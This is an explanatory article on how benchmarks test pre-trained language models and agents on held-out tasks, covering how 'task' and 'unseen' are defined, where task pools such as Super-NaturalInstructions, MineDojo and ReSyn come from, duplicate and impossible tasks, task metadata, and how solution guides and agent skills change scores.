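# Benchmarks of Held-Out Tasks: How Pre-Trained Models Are Tested on Tasks They Were Not Trained On

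## What does it mean to test a pre-trained model on unseen tasks?

A held-out-task benchmark tests whether an AI model can do kinds of tasks that were left out of its training. The designers collect tasks, set some aside for training and score models on the rest. The large collections of language tasks appeared in 2021 and 2022. Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to agents, which are models that act in games, on websites or in simulated homes. Researchers treat high scores as evidence that a model has learned something general and not just a set of separate skills. The strength of that evidence depends on how the designers define "task" and "unseen", and their definitions differ.

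### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting missing pieces, usually the next word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Its pre-training included no exercises designed to teach translation or summarising, so any ability it has at such tasks comes from examples that happened to be in the text.

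Suppose an online shop wants to use such a model to sort its customers' emails into complaints and everything else. One way is to fine-tune the model. Staff label old emails by hand, and the shop continues training the model on them, which changes its parameters again. Brown and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

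The shop could also leave the parameters unchanged and specify the task entirely in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction ("Say whether this email is a complaint") and the email itself. One-shot use adds a demonstration, which is another email with its correct label. Few-shot use adds several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes demonstrations as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has from pre-training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Demonstrations also show the expected answer format, which an instruction alone can leave unclear even to a person.

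Instruction tuning combines the two approaches. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on a mixture of more than 60 datasets, with every example phrased as an instruction, and then gave the resulting model, FLAN, instructions for other tasks. Tasks in the mixture are called seen tasks, and those that the designers keep out of it and use only for evaluation are called held-out, or unseen, tasks.

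### New emails and new tasks

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its model on 5,000 labelled emails and tests it on 500 more from the same stack. A good score shows that the model can handle new instances, where an instance is one input with its correct output. It doesn't show whether the model can summarise an email in one line or check a draft reply against the shop's refund policy. Those are new tasks, where a task is a kind of problem with its own goal and many instances. A temporary worker could start on either after a sentence or two of explanation.

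In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish instance-level from task-level generalisation. To measure instance-level generalisation, a researcher splits the instances of one task into a training set and a test set. To measure task-level generalisation, the researcher splits the tasks themselves into two non-overlapping sets, T_seen and T_unseen, then trains on instances from T_seen and tests on instances from T_unseen.

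For a long time, hardly anyone in language research tested models on unseen tasks. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and describe decades in which the only common requirement was that training and test data differ, usually through a random split of one dataset. Scores on such splits rose very fast. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. But other studies repeatedly found that models with excellent scores relied on shallow cues, or did worse when the test text came from another genre or topic. A high score on new instances of a known task was therefore rather weak evidence of broader ability.

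People do well on new tasks. When Mishra and colleagues gave annotators written instructions for 12 language tasks and 240 instances to answer, their answers were more than 96% accurate.

### What counts as a task

"The meaning of 'task' is overloaded," wrote Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*. Answering questions can count as one task, or answering yes/no questions can count as one and answering questions about a passage as another. Their benchmark, CrossFit (2021), holds 160 language tasks and defines each one purely by labelled examples:

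T = (D_train, D_dev, D_test)

Each D is a set of pairs (x, y) of input text and correct output text. Under this definition, the shop's complaint-spotting task is its set of labelled emails, and it needs no statement of the goal. Because only the examples convey the task, CrossFit has to fine-tune a model briefly on each unseen task before testing it, using 16 examples per class for classification and 32 for most other kinds of task. "Few-shot" in CrossFit therefore involves changing the model's parameters, which the GPT-3 usage of the term rules out.

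Other designers add an instruction. Natural Instructions (2021), the benchmark that Mishra and colleagues built, contains 61 tasks, and its successor Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), from Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types. In both, a task t consists of an instruction I_t and a set of instances, and the model M has to satisfy

M(I_t, x) = y

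for every input x and correct output y in the set. For the shop, I_t might read "Say whether this email is a complaint; a question about delivery times is not one". The instruction can be fuller than that. In Super-NaturalInstructions it averages 57 words of definition and comes with examples of right and wrong answers, so a test on an "instruction" there may be few-shot as well. The same source text can yield several tasks, too: from one reading-comprehension dataset, Mishra and colleagues made one task of writing questions and another of answering them.

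Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a fairly small model, on increasing numbers of tasks. It got better at unseen tasks when it received the instructions, but showed no sign of improvement without them.

Neither definition suits an agent very well, because an agent's output is a string of actions and many different strings may do the job. MineDojo (2022), a benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, therefore defines a task through an environment, a program in which the agent acts and which reports success or failure. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, list five parts:

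- a goal in plain English
- guidance, meaning hints or steps towards the goal
- the starting conditions, such as the terrain and what the agent carries
- a success test f_S, which maps the current state of the game world to 0 or 1
- an optional reward function that gives finer-grained credit along the way

The shop could set "refund this customer" as a task in a simulated copy of its order system, with a success test that checks whether the right sum reached the right account, regardless of the steps taken. MineDojo has 1,581 tasks with this kind of test. It also has 1,560 "creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house, for which nobody could write one, so human judges or a model trained on Minecraft videos assess the results.

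ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that began with Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), has used two of these definitions in turn. In the 2019 version and in ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a task is a very small set of examples, a handful of before-and-after pairs of coloured grids from which the test-taker must infer the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games and gives the agent no instructions, so working out the goal is part of the task.

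Benchmarks also differ in how much they count as one task. T0 (2021) is an instruction-tuned model with its own set of held-out tests. The paper that introduced it, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), uses "task" for a general ability tested by a group of datasets, and sorts its 62 datasets into 12 tasks. OPT-IML Bench (2022), which merges eight earlier collections, has 1,991 tasks, but *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses "task" and "dataset" interchangeably. A T0 task is closer to an OPT-IML Bench category, which is a group of tasks that the designers judge to be of one type. Task counts are therefore a poor guide to which benchmark is more varied.

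### How far the new task is from the old ones

Summarising an email is a bigger step from spotting complaints than spotting urgent emails is. Iyer and colleagues built OPT-IML Bench to measure three such distances separately, and they form a ladder of difficulty:

1. **New instances of seen tasks.** The model has trained on spotting complaints and gets complaints it has not met.
2. **New tasks from seen categories.** The model has trained on spotting complaints and spotting spam, and now has to pick out urgent emails. All of these are classification.
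3. **Tasks from unseen categories.** The model has trained only on classifying emails and now has to write a summary of one.

Researchers have used "unseen" in different senses. Some early work called a dataset unseen if it was missing from training, even when closely related datasets were included. Wei and colleagues were stricter. Before testing FLAN on entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed all entailment and paraphrase datasets from its training.

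Agent research has the same ambiguity. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) tests on new specifications, such as a new target location, within the 15 task domains covered in training, and states that these are not unseen categories. The official test splits of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two popular text-based simulations, also stay within known groups of tasks, six in ALFWorld and ten in ScienceWorld. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning already comes close to the maximum score on ALFWorld, and holds out entire groups to make the test harder.

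Performance tends to drop at greater distances. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that were trained in some environments by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and then tested in others. They usually improved in the new environments too, but by less. Sometimes training made them worse in a new environment. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, the 7-billion-parameter models' score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

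Sorting tasks into categories is a matter of human judgment. Webson and colleagues call the categorisation of language tasks "fuzzy" and point to commonsense reasoning, a label that covers datasets from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. A task from an "unseen category" may still closely resemble a training task that was put in a different category.

### Unseen by what, and by whom

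Even a task from a new category may be unseen in one sense and thoroughly familiar in another.

In the narrowest sense, a task is unseen if it is **absent from the benchmark's training tasks**. Wang and colleagues call a task unseen if its instances were not used to train the model. Designers can enforce this because they have the list of training tasks, provided they also catch tasks that share underlying data. The distinction is less clear when several agents learn together. In *MemCo* (2026), an environment is unseen for an agent if that agent gathered no experience there before the test, but the agent may still receive other agents' experience through a shared memory.

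**Absence from pre-training** is much harder to establish. The shop may never have trained its model on summaries, but the web contains many of them. Webson and colleagues point to web pages that list trivia questions with their answers, which can serve as training data for a trivia task. They suspect that such material explains a good part of zero-shot ability. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

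In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on real relations and on scrambled versions that could have appeared in text only by accident. The model learned the real relations more easily, but it could also learn the scrambled ones.

A task can also be **unknown to the developers**. An engineer who knows that the shop's next test will be on summaries can collect summaries, or rewrite the prompt until summaries come out well. The model has still never trained on the test task, but the engineer has prepared for it. Chollet separates "system-centric" generalisation, to situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalisation, to situations new to both the system and its developers. He objected that, in benchmarks such as GLUE, adding more tasks does not help much if developers know them all in advance.

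Most benchmarks guarantee only that the held-out tasks are not among their own training tasks. The language collections draw heavily on public datasets, so their designers cannot prevent others from pre-training on the material or developers from reading it. Hupkes and colleagues point out that in studies that fine-tune on one set of tasks and test on another, the pre-training data is uncontrolled, and researchers can inspect only the relation between the fine-tuning data and the test data.

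Some designers take extra precautions. For T0, Webson and colleagues checked the pre-training text for leaked test data, and they did not use held-out tasks to choose between prompts or saved versions of the model. CrossFit and OPT-IML Bench set aside development tasks for tuning settings, so that researchers need not tune on the final test. Developers still know what the test tasks are, but these rules limit how they use that knowledge.

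ARC-AGI uses a private set of tasks that are never published for official scoring, to keep models from learning them in training. Models may have seen its public tasks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games but declines to call this a held-out evaluation, because two of the models tested were released after the games.

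## Where do the tasks come from, and who checks them?

A thousand tasks are more than one research group can easily write by hand. Designers have reached that number by asking volunteers for tasks, filling in templates and searching the web for ideas, having a language model write tasks as programs, and combining existing tasks. These methods differ greatly in how closely anyone checks a task before including it.

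### Tasks from volunteers

Wang and colleagues built Super-NaturalInstructions through an open call on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The 1,616 tasks came from 88 people, including students who contributed as part of a class project. They drew on three kinds of material:

- public datasets that language researchers had already built
- by-products of building such datasets, such as the ratings that paid workers gave to draft questions
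- invented exercises that a person can grasp from a few sentences, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters

Many datasets come with the instructions that their original annotators followed. Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse these instructions so that an ordinary reader could understand the task.

A script first checked that each submission had the required fields, no duplicate instances and labels that were not too lopsided. (If 95% of the shop's emails are not complaints, a model can score 95% by never reporting one.) Then one or two other contributors judged whether an average speaker of the language could do the task from the instructions. This review usually took four to six rounds over several days. Finally, three crowdworkers (people paid for small online jobs) commented on the instructions for each task, and one of the authors revised the wording.

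The crowdworkers saw only English tasks, because good workers in other languages are hard to find. The other 576 tasks, more than a third of the pool, skipped this step. The human checks also focused on the instructions, so where the correct answers came from an existing dataset, all three stages could easily have missed a mistake by the original annotators.

A pool made largely from existing datasets also reflects the kinds of tasks the field usually builds datasets for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pool leans towards English and towards short answers, and suggest that the bias towards short answers may reflect which tasks were available. Identifying complaints would be a typical task in such a pool, but writing a two-page reply to an angry customer would be unusual. A model can therefore do well on most of the pool without writing anything long.

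### Templates and YouTube tutorials

Fan and colleagues used templates to make MineDojo's 1,581 automatically scored tasks, which they call "programmatic". A harvesting template has slots for the item to collect, the agent's starting equipment and the conditions in the game world, such as terrain and weather. The researchers generated all the combinations and removed impossible ones, such as growing certain plants in a desert.

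The 1,560 creative tasks came from three sources. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 and drew another 1,042 from Minecraft tutorials on YouTube. An annotator first spent a few seconds accepting or rejecting each video based only on its title. An annotator could then watch each accepted video and reject it, keep its title as the goal or write a better description. Fan and colleagues got the remaining 302 tasks by giving GPT-3 some of the existing ones as examples and asking for more.

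The documentation, MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite*, gives the size of each template group:

| Origin | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest templates | 895 | collect wool, starting with shears and a sheep nearby |
| Combat templates | 471 | fight a bat in a forest with a wooden sword |
| Tool-making ("tech tree") templates | 213 | make a diamond sword from nothing |
| Survival templates | 2 | stay alive, starting with a sword and food |
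| Written by hand | 216 | race by riding a pig |
| YouTube tutorials | 1,042 | grow a cactus up to the sky |
| GPT-3 | 302 | copy the Eiffel Tower in iron blocks |

The software that researchers install has slightly fewer tasks. Its download page, MineDojo's *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agents with Internet-Scale Knowledge*, lists 1,572 programmatic and 1,558 creative tasks, so two studies that both report using "all of MineDojo" may have used slightly different sets of tasks.

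### Tasks that a language model writes as programs

With templates, people still have to think of each kind of task. In February 2026, He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, handed most of that work to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. The model wrote each task as a short program, an environment with three parts:

1. An **instance generator** produces a random problem s at a chosen difficulty level from 1 to 5.
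2. A function O(s) turns that problem into a question in plain English.
3. A **verifier** R(s, a) returns 1 if the answer a is correct for the problem s, and 0 if it is not.

Such a program can supply as many instances as anyone wants and mark the answers to all of them. One of the ReSyn programs generates grids of random digits. At difficulty 2 it might produce this one:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
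1 4 7 2
```

The task is to find the path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, with the lowest total of the numbers on its squares. The verifier computes the lowest total for each square from the totals for the squares above it and to its left. The answer here is 24, reached by going down the left side and then along the bottom. Routes through the tempting 1 in the second row total at least 25.

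He and colleagues started from about 100 keywords, such as "stable matching" and "date calculation", and had the model write eight programs for each. The same model then reviewed the code and some sample questions. To pass, a program had to check an answer directly against the rules, as one can check a finished sudoku without the solution, or quickly compute something laborious to work out by hand, as the grid program does. The model revised the programs that failed and reviewed them once more.

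In a final test, the model tried problems at all five difficulty levels. He and colleagues kept a program only if the model's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose, which removed tasks that the model always or never solved. This left 418 of the roughly 800 programs.

These filters take little effort to run, but they have limitations. The last test can't distinguish broken tasks from very hard ones, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 fails both. The pool therefore contains only tasks that this model could solve at least some of the time. The same model also wrote the programs and reviewed them, so a misunderstanding in the first step could easily go unnoticed in the later ones. The keywords are also not all distinct, since the list includes both "topological sort" and "topological sorting".

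ReSyn is a pool of training tasks, though the same method could supply held-out tasks. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it by reinforcement learning, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, an existing set of 23 reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. Some of the keywords came from showing Claude one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task. He and colleagues think leakage is unlikely because a keyword is only a word or two long, but the keywords still steered the training tasks towards the topics of the test, which makes the test tasks less "unseen".

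### Tasks made from other tasks

ReSyn grows one environment at a time, as does RLVE, another set of several hundred environments. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) instead combines existing environments. Two environments can be combined when the first one's output is of the same type as the second one's input. If the first computes f(x) and the second computes g(x), the new environment computes g(f(x)), and a program can still check the answer.

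Suppose that one environment sorts a list of numbers, another removes the first number and a third adds up what is left. Starting from [3, 1, 2], the chain gives [1, 2, 3], then [2, 3], then 5. Xiang and colleagues turn such material into four kinds of question:

- *Sequential*: the model gets the starting list and the steps in order, and has to give every intermediate result. Its reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake.
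- *Parallel*: the model solves several unrelated problems in one answer, and its reward is the share it gets right.
- *Sort*: the model gets the start, the final result and the steps in scrambled order, and has to find an order that works. Here it must sort before removing a number, because the other way round gives 3.
- *Select*: this is the same as Sort, except that some of the steps on offer don't belong, such as "double every number".

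Xiang and colleagues took some of their 300 basic environments from collections of programming problems, got others from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote the rest themselves. They kept an environment only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 95% of its sample problems. A score that high is good evidence that the question and the verifier agree. ReSyn's filter would discard many of these environments as too easy, but Xiang and colleagues could make the problems harder afterwards by lengthening the chain. A program then ran every chain and discarded any step that crashed, took more than two seconds or led back to an earlier value. It also discarded results of 0 or 1, which a model could guess too easily.

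This pool was also for training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on combinations of just 50 environments averaged 50.8 across six outside benchmarks, while one trained on all 300 without combining them averaged 50.4. Training on combinations of all 300 raised the average to 51.9, so having more basic environments still helped, though the differences are small.

### Duplicates and impossible tasks

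Few people ever look at most of the tasks in a large pool. Fan and colleagues tested their agent on 12 of MineDojo's roughly 3,000 tasks, too few to reveal much about the rest. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) went through the MineDojo list while building their own Minecraft benchmark, *MCU*, and found two main faults.

One problem was repetition. Creative task 699 is to "make a nether portal", and creative task 1236 is to "build a nether portal". Both came from YouTube, where many tutorials teach the same thing.

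The other was that people could not do many of the creative tasks either. Examples include designing a transport system for "your city" and building a life-sized copy of "your house", although an agent has no house to copy. Tasks that GPT-3 made up don't come with a video of somebody attempting them, as tasks from YouTube tutorials do.

Zheng and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how much of the pool is affected. They also had a rival benchmark to promote. They are not entirely consistent about what "impossible" means, calling the transport task unsolvable in one place and an extreme challenge even for humans in another. Still, anyone can confirm the duplicate by reading the two entries.

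The MCU benchmark used GPT-4o to write the starting conditions for each task and then check its own work. If the task was to hunt a sheep and the setup contained only cows, GPT-4o had to try again. The setup then had to run in the game without errors. This catches missing materials, but a task can be impossible to complete even if its setup runs.

### Why a thousand variants are not a thousand tasks

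Templates cause a less obvious problem, because they can produce many similar tasks without any of them being faulty. MineDojo counts "harvest wool" as four tasks, depending on whether the agent starts with shears and whether a sheep is nearby. An agent that cannot recognise a sheep will fail all four. In the combat group, four terrains and two lighting conditions can turn one fight into eight tasks, and changes of equipment can add more.

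Such results are correlated, so each extra variant adds less information than a new kind of task would. Statisticians have a standard formula for this, which they also use for surveys that question several people in each household. If n tasks fall into equal families of m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the pool is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Take 1,000 tasks made from 50 templates, with 20 variants each. If variants of one template had nothing in common (ρ = 0), they would count as 1,000 tasks. If an agent always passed or failed all 20 together (ρ = 1), they would count as 50. At ρ = 0.5, they count as about 95.

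The same thing happens without templates. All eight word-analogy tasks that Wang and colleagues set aside for evaluation come from a single source. Combined environments also share parts, so a model that cannot sort a list will make mistakes in every chain that includes sorting.

Variety also seems to matter in training. He et al. kept the number of training problems at about 16,000 and changed how many programs they came from. The model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with 400 programs, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. Scores did not rise steadily with the number of programs, but the model did clearly best with the widest selection.

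Zheng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a task by its goal alone. In MCU, "mine stone" is one task regardless of the weather or the tool. MineDojo's four wool tasks would count as one under that rule. But they also generate tasks of the form "craft item X" from the game's list of craftable items, so MCU's 3,452 tasks are not fully independent either.

Variants are still useful because they test whether an agent can do the same task under different conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT, an agent that takes its goal from a demonstration video, on easy and hard versions of six tasks. Its average progress score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.50 on the easy versions to 0.36 on the hard ones. On "sleep in bed", it scored 0.85 when the bed was directly in front of it on an open plain, but 0.50 when both were inside a house. GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest instead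 of the bed, or walked out of the house.

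## What is recorded about each task, and should the model see it?

Zheng and colleagues could compare GROOT on easy and hard versions of a task only because they had recorded which version was which. Such records are called task metadata. Some metadata goes to the model as instructions. Researchers use other parts to divide up the task pool, mark answers and break down results, and some of these would ruin the test if the model saw them. The hardest decision is whether to show the model the solution guide, because doing so changes what the test measures.

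### Two task records

This record from Super-NaturalInstructions is slightly shortened. Wang and colleagues adapted the task from RTE, an existing set of sentence pairs:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | task1344_rte_textual_entailment |
| Type (one of 76) | textual entailment |
| Language (one of 55) | English |
| Domain (from a list of 33) | what the texts are about, such as politics or medicine |
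| Definition | Decide whether the second sentence clearly follows from the first. Answer "1" if it does and "0" if it does not. |
| Positive example | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." Output: 0 |
| Explanation | The second sentence contradicts the first. |
| Negative example | Valero, an energy company, found damage at its 250,000-barrel-per-day refinery. / Valero produces 250,000 barrels per day. Output: 0 |
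| Explanation | The second sentence follows from the first, so the output should have been 1. |
| Instance | Aristide "killed a conference" called by Prime Minister Malval. / Aristide had Malval murdered. Acceptable outputs: ["0"] |

The negative example, which shows the model a wrong answer to avoid, is debatable. Valero could own other refineries, so a careful reader might well prefer the "wrong" answer, yet the example passed the benchmark's reviews.

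The average task has 2.8 positive examples, 2.4 negative ones and about 3,100 instances. The earlier Natural Instructions also had separate fields for a title, a short prompt, things to avoid and points to emphasise. Wang and colleagues dropped the title and prompt and merged the other two fields into the definition, which made tasks easier to collect.

Fan and colleagues write the five parts of a MineDojo task as

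T = (G, 𝒢, I, f_S, f_R)

and illustrate them with a task about the Nether, an underworld that Minecraft players reach through a portal:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal, G | bring a pig into Nether |
| Guidance, 𝒢 | 1. Find a pig in the ordinary world. 2. Right-click on it with a lead. 3. Right-click on the portal with the pig on the lead. 4. The portal pulls the pig through. |
| Starting conditions, I | the terrain, the weather and what the agent carries |
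| Success test, f_S | 1 if the pig is in the Nether, otherwise 0 |
| Reward, f_R | optional |

Only a small subset of tasks have the optional reward, because it takes a lot of work to write. For "milk a cow", Fan and colleagues used

r_t = 10 · max(d_(t−1) − d_t, 0) + 200 · [milk collected]

where d_t is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached by time t, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent has collected the milk and 0 otherwise. The agent earns a little for each step closer and a lot for the milk. The formula relies on distance readings that are not part of the agent's standard view of the game.

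MineDojo's software also stores the origin of each creative task. For YouTube tasks it adds the video's identifier and the start and end times.

The fields have four main uses:

| Use | Super-NaturalInstructions | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model | definition, examples, explanations | goal, guidance |
| Splitting the pool | type, source dataset | task group, origin |
| Scoring | acceptable outputs, scoring rule for the type | success test |
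| Reporting results by group | type, domain, language | task group, difficulty |

MineDojo's difficulty labels cover only a starter set of 64 tasks, which Fan and colleagues sorted into "standard" and "difficult" using their own knowledge of the game.

### Which parts of the instruction help

In 2022, Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of the instruction helps a model. They repeatedly fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a language model, changing only the text that came with each input. They tested each resulting model on unseen English tasks, using the same kind of text it was trained with. The scores are in ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the output matches the words of a correct answer, in the same order.

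| Text shown with each input | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Source dataset and task type only | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two positive examples | 49.3 |
| Definition, one positive example | 52.4 |
| Definition, two positive examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, four positive examples | 53.5 |
| Definition, two positive and two negative examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, two positive and two negative examples, explanations | 52.6 |

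The labels that researchers use to sort tasks help the model very little. With them, it scores 21.2, below the 28.5 that a program gets by copying the answer from a random example. Most of the improvement comes from the definition and the first one or two examples. Negative examples did not raise the score here, and explanations lowered it by 1.7 points.

The result for explanations may not hold for current models. Wang and colleagues suggested that more powerful models might benefit from explanations. They also cut off inputs at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the longest prompts may have lost some text.

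The model also needs to be trained on the kind of instruction it gets in the test. The version trained on two examples without a definition scored 22.4 when it got a definition without examples, while the version trained on both a definition and examples scored 42.1. A model can therefore score low on an unseen task because the format is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened to T0, which scored 32.3 on their benchmark, barely above the 30.2 of a similar model without instruction tuning.

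The length of task definitions varies a lot between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues count an average of 8 words per definition in FLAN's collection, 57 in Super-NaturalInstructions and 134 in Natural Instructions.

### How a guide changes the test

A task description states what the agent should achieve, and a solution guide explains how. For the shop's refund task, the description might be "Refund this customer". The guide might say to look up the order, check that the return has arrived, subtract the postage and pay the rest to the original card.

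An agent without the guide has to work out these steps and then carry them out. As a rough model,

P(success) = P(finds a working method) × P(carries it out, given the method)

If the guide is correct and the agent always follows it, the first factor becomes 1. Suppose the agent completes 30% of refunds without the guide and 60% with it. It can carry out the method 60% of the time, and it finds a working method on its own about half the time (0.30 / 0.60). With only one of these scores, the shop couldn't tell whether to write better guides or look for a more reliable agent.

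Some benchmarks test only one of these situations. Lu, Salvador and colleagues (2022), in *ASC me to Do Anything*, trained agents in simulated homes on chores such as putting a fork in a cup and moving both to the counter. They modelled these chores on ALFRED, a household benchmark with step-by-step instructions, but gave their agents only the goal.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Vichare and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a written procedure of the kind that companies give their staff, and builds its tasks from these procedures. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes the benchmark as having more than 2,000 tasks from 12 areas of business, and cites success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both are 2025 models, and both failed more than a quarter of the time despite having an expert's procedure.

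Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, tested both situations. They had models play 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, for up to 500 steps per game. Each model played once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets give graded and often cryptic hints, so the model still has to work out what they mean and when they apply. The score is the average percentage of a game's checkpoints that the model reached:

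| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini look about equally good without hints, but Gemini gets almost twice as far with hints. A benchmark that reported results for only one condition, or the average of the two, would hide this difference.

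### Agents with and without written procedures

In 2026, most of this research has been about "skills". A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference documents. It is often more than a solution guide, because an agent can run a script without understanding the method.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight areas, from office work to cybersecurity. Each task comes with an instruction, a self-contained computer environment, one or more skills, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The agent never gets the reference solution or the checking program. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools.

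The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts. These four used the same harness, OpenHands:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

GLM 5.1 scored 13 points below Claude Opus 4.8 without skills and 4 points above it with them. The gain from skills also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in two harnesses without skills (43.0% and 42.1%), but with skills it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

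A model that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

With the skills, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g = 0.197 / 0.532 = 0.37. The skills therefore removed 37% of its failures, compared with an average of 25.5% across the 18 combinations.

Skills helped most in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. They helped least in mathematics and operations research (45.7% to 55.4%) and in software engineering (37.6% to 49.2%). Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to models having already learned the usual procedures in those fields during pre-training.

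These averages probably overstate how much a typical skill helps, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also didn't control for prompt length, so some of the gain could come from the additional text rather than the procedure it describes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) mentions a study that did control for length, by using an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length.

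*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier SkillsBench evaluation with 86 tasks and seven combinations, in which the pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain was almost the same in the later evaluation, although the tasks and models had changed.

Other experiments found much less benefit. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 1,000 tasks with four models. Adding a skill to the prompt lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2% and increased token use by 72% to 394%. Most of the losses were on easy early tasks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which also compares paired runs, concludes that a skill's value depends on whether it supplies a procedure that the agent would not follow by default.

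These results are compatible with those of SkillsBench. Web development is a field that models' training covers well, and SkillsBench matched its tasks with skills chosen by experts. A benchmark can therefore report how a particular guide affects a particular model's performance on a particular task, but a general figure for the effect of guides would not be very informative.

The agent also has to open the guide and follow it, as *Skill Roulette* (2026) points out. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The researchers first told the agent to load the right skills, then let it decide for itself, and later made it search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance fell substantially over these stages. Without the skills made for these tasks in the collection, agents did little better than with no skills at all.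 Benchmarks should therefore record both whether the agent had a guide and whether it opened it.

Even when an agent uses a guide, the gain reflects more than its ability to work out a method. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites an analysis in which skills mostly kept the agent to a procedure (65.7% of cases) and rarely supplied knowledge (4.5%). An agent may know how to issue a refund but forget to subtract the postage without a reminder in the guide. In that case, the guide would raise both factors in the rough model above.

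### Wrong guides

GPT-3 wrote MineDojo's guides. Fan and colleagues prompted it with "How to {task goal} in Minecraft?" and asked it to think step by step. According to the MineDojo documentation, most tasks have such a guide. The 1,042 YouTube tasks do not, because the video's narration can serve as one. Fan and colleagues did not use the guides for their own agent, so their experiments don't show whether the guides help.

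Some of MineDojo's guides would not work if an agent followed them. The hardest task is to defeat the Ender Dragon. According to its guide, the agent should go to the Nether and follow the endermen (a kind of monster) to the dragon. An agent that did this would never find the dragon, because it lives in a different dimension called the End. The pig guide also has a mistake, because it has the player right-click on a portal, but Minecraft portals work when something enters them.

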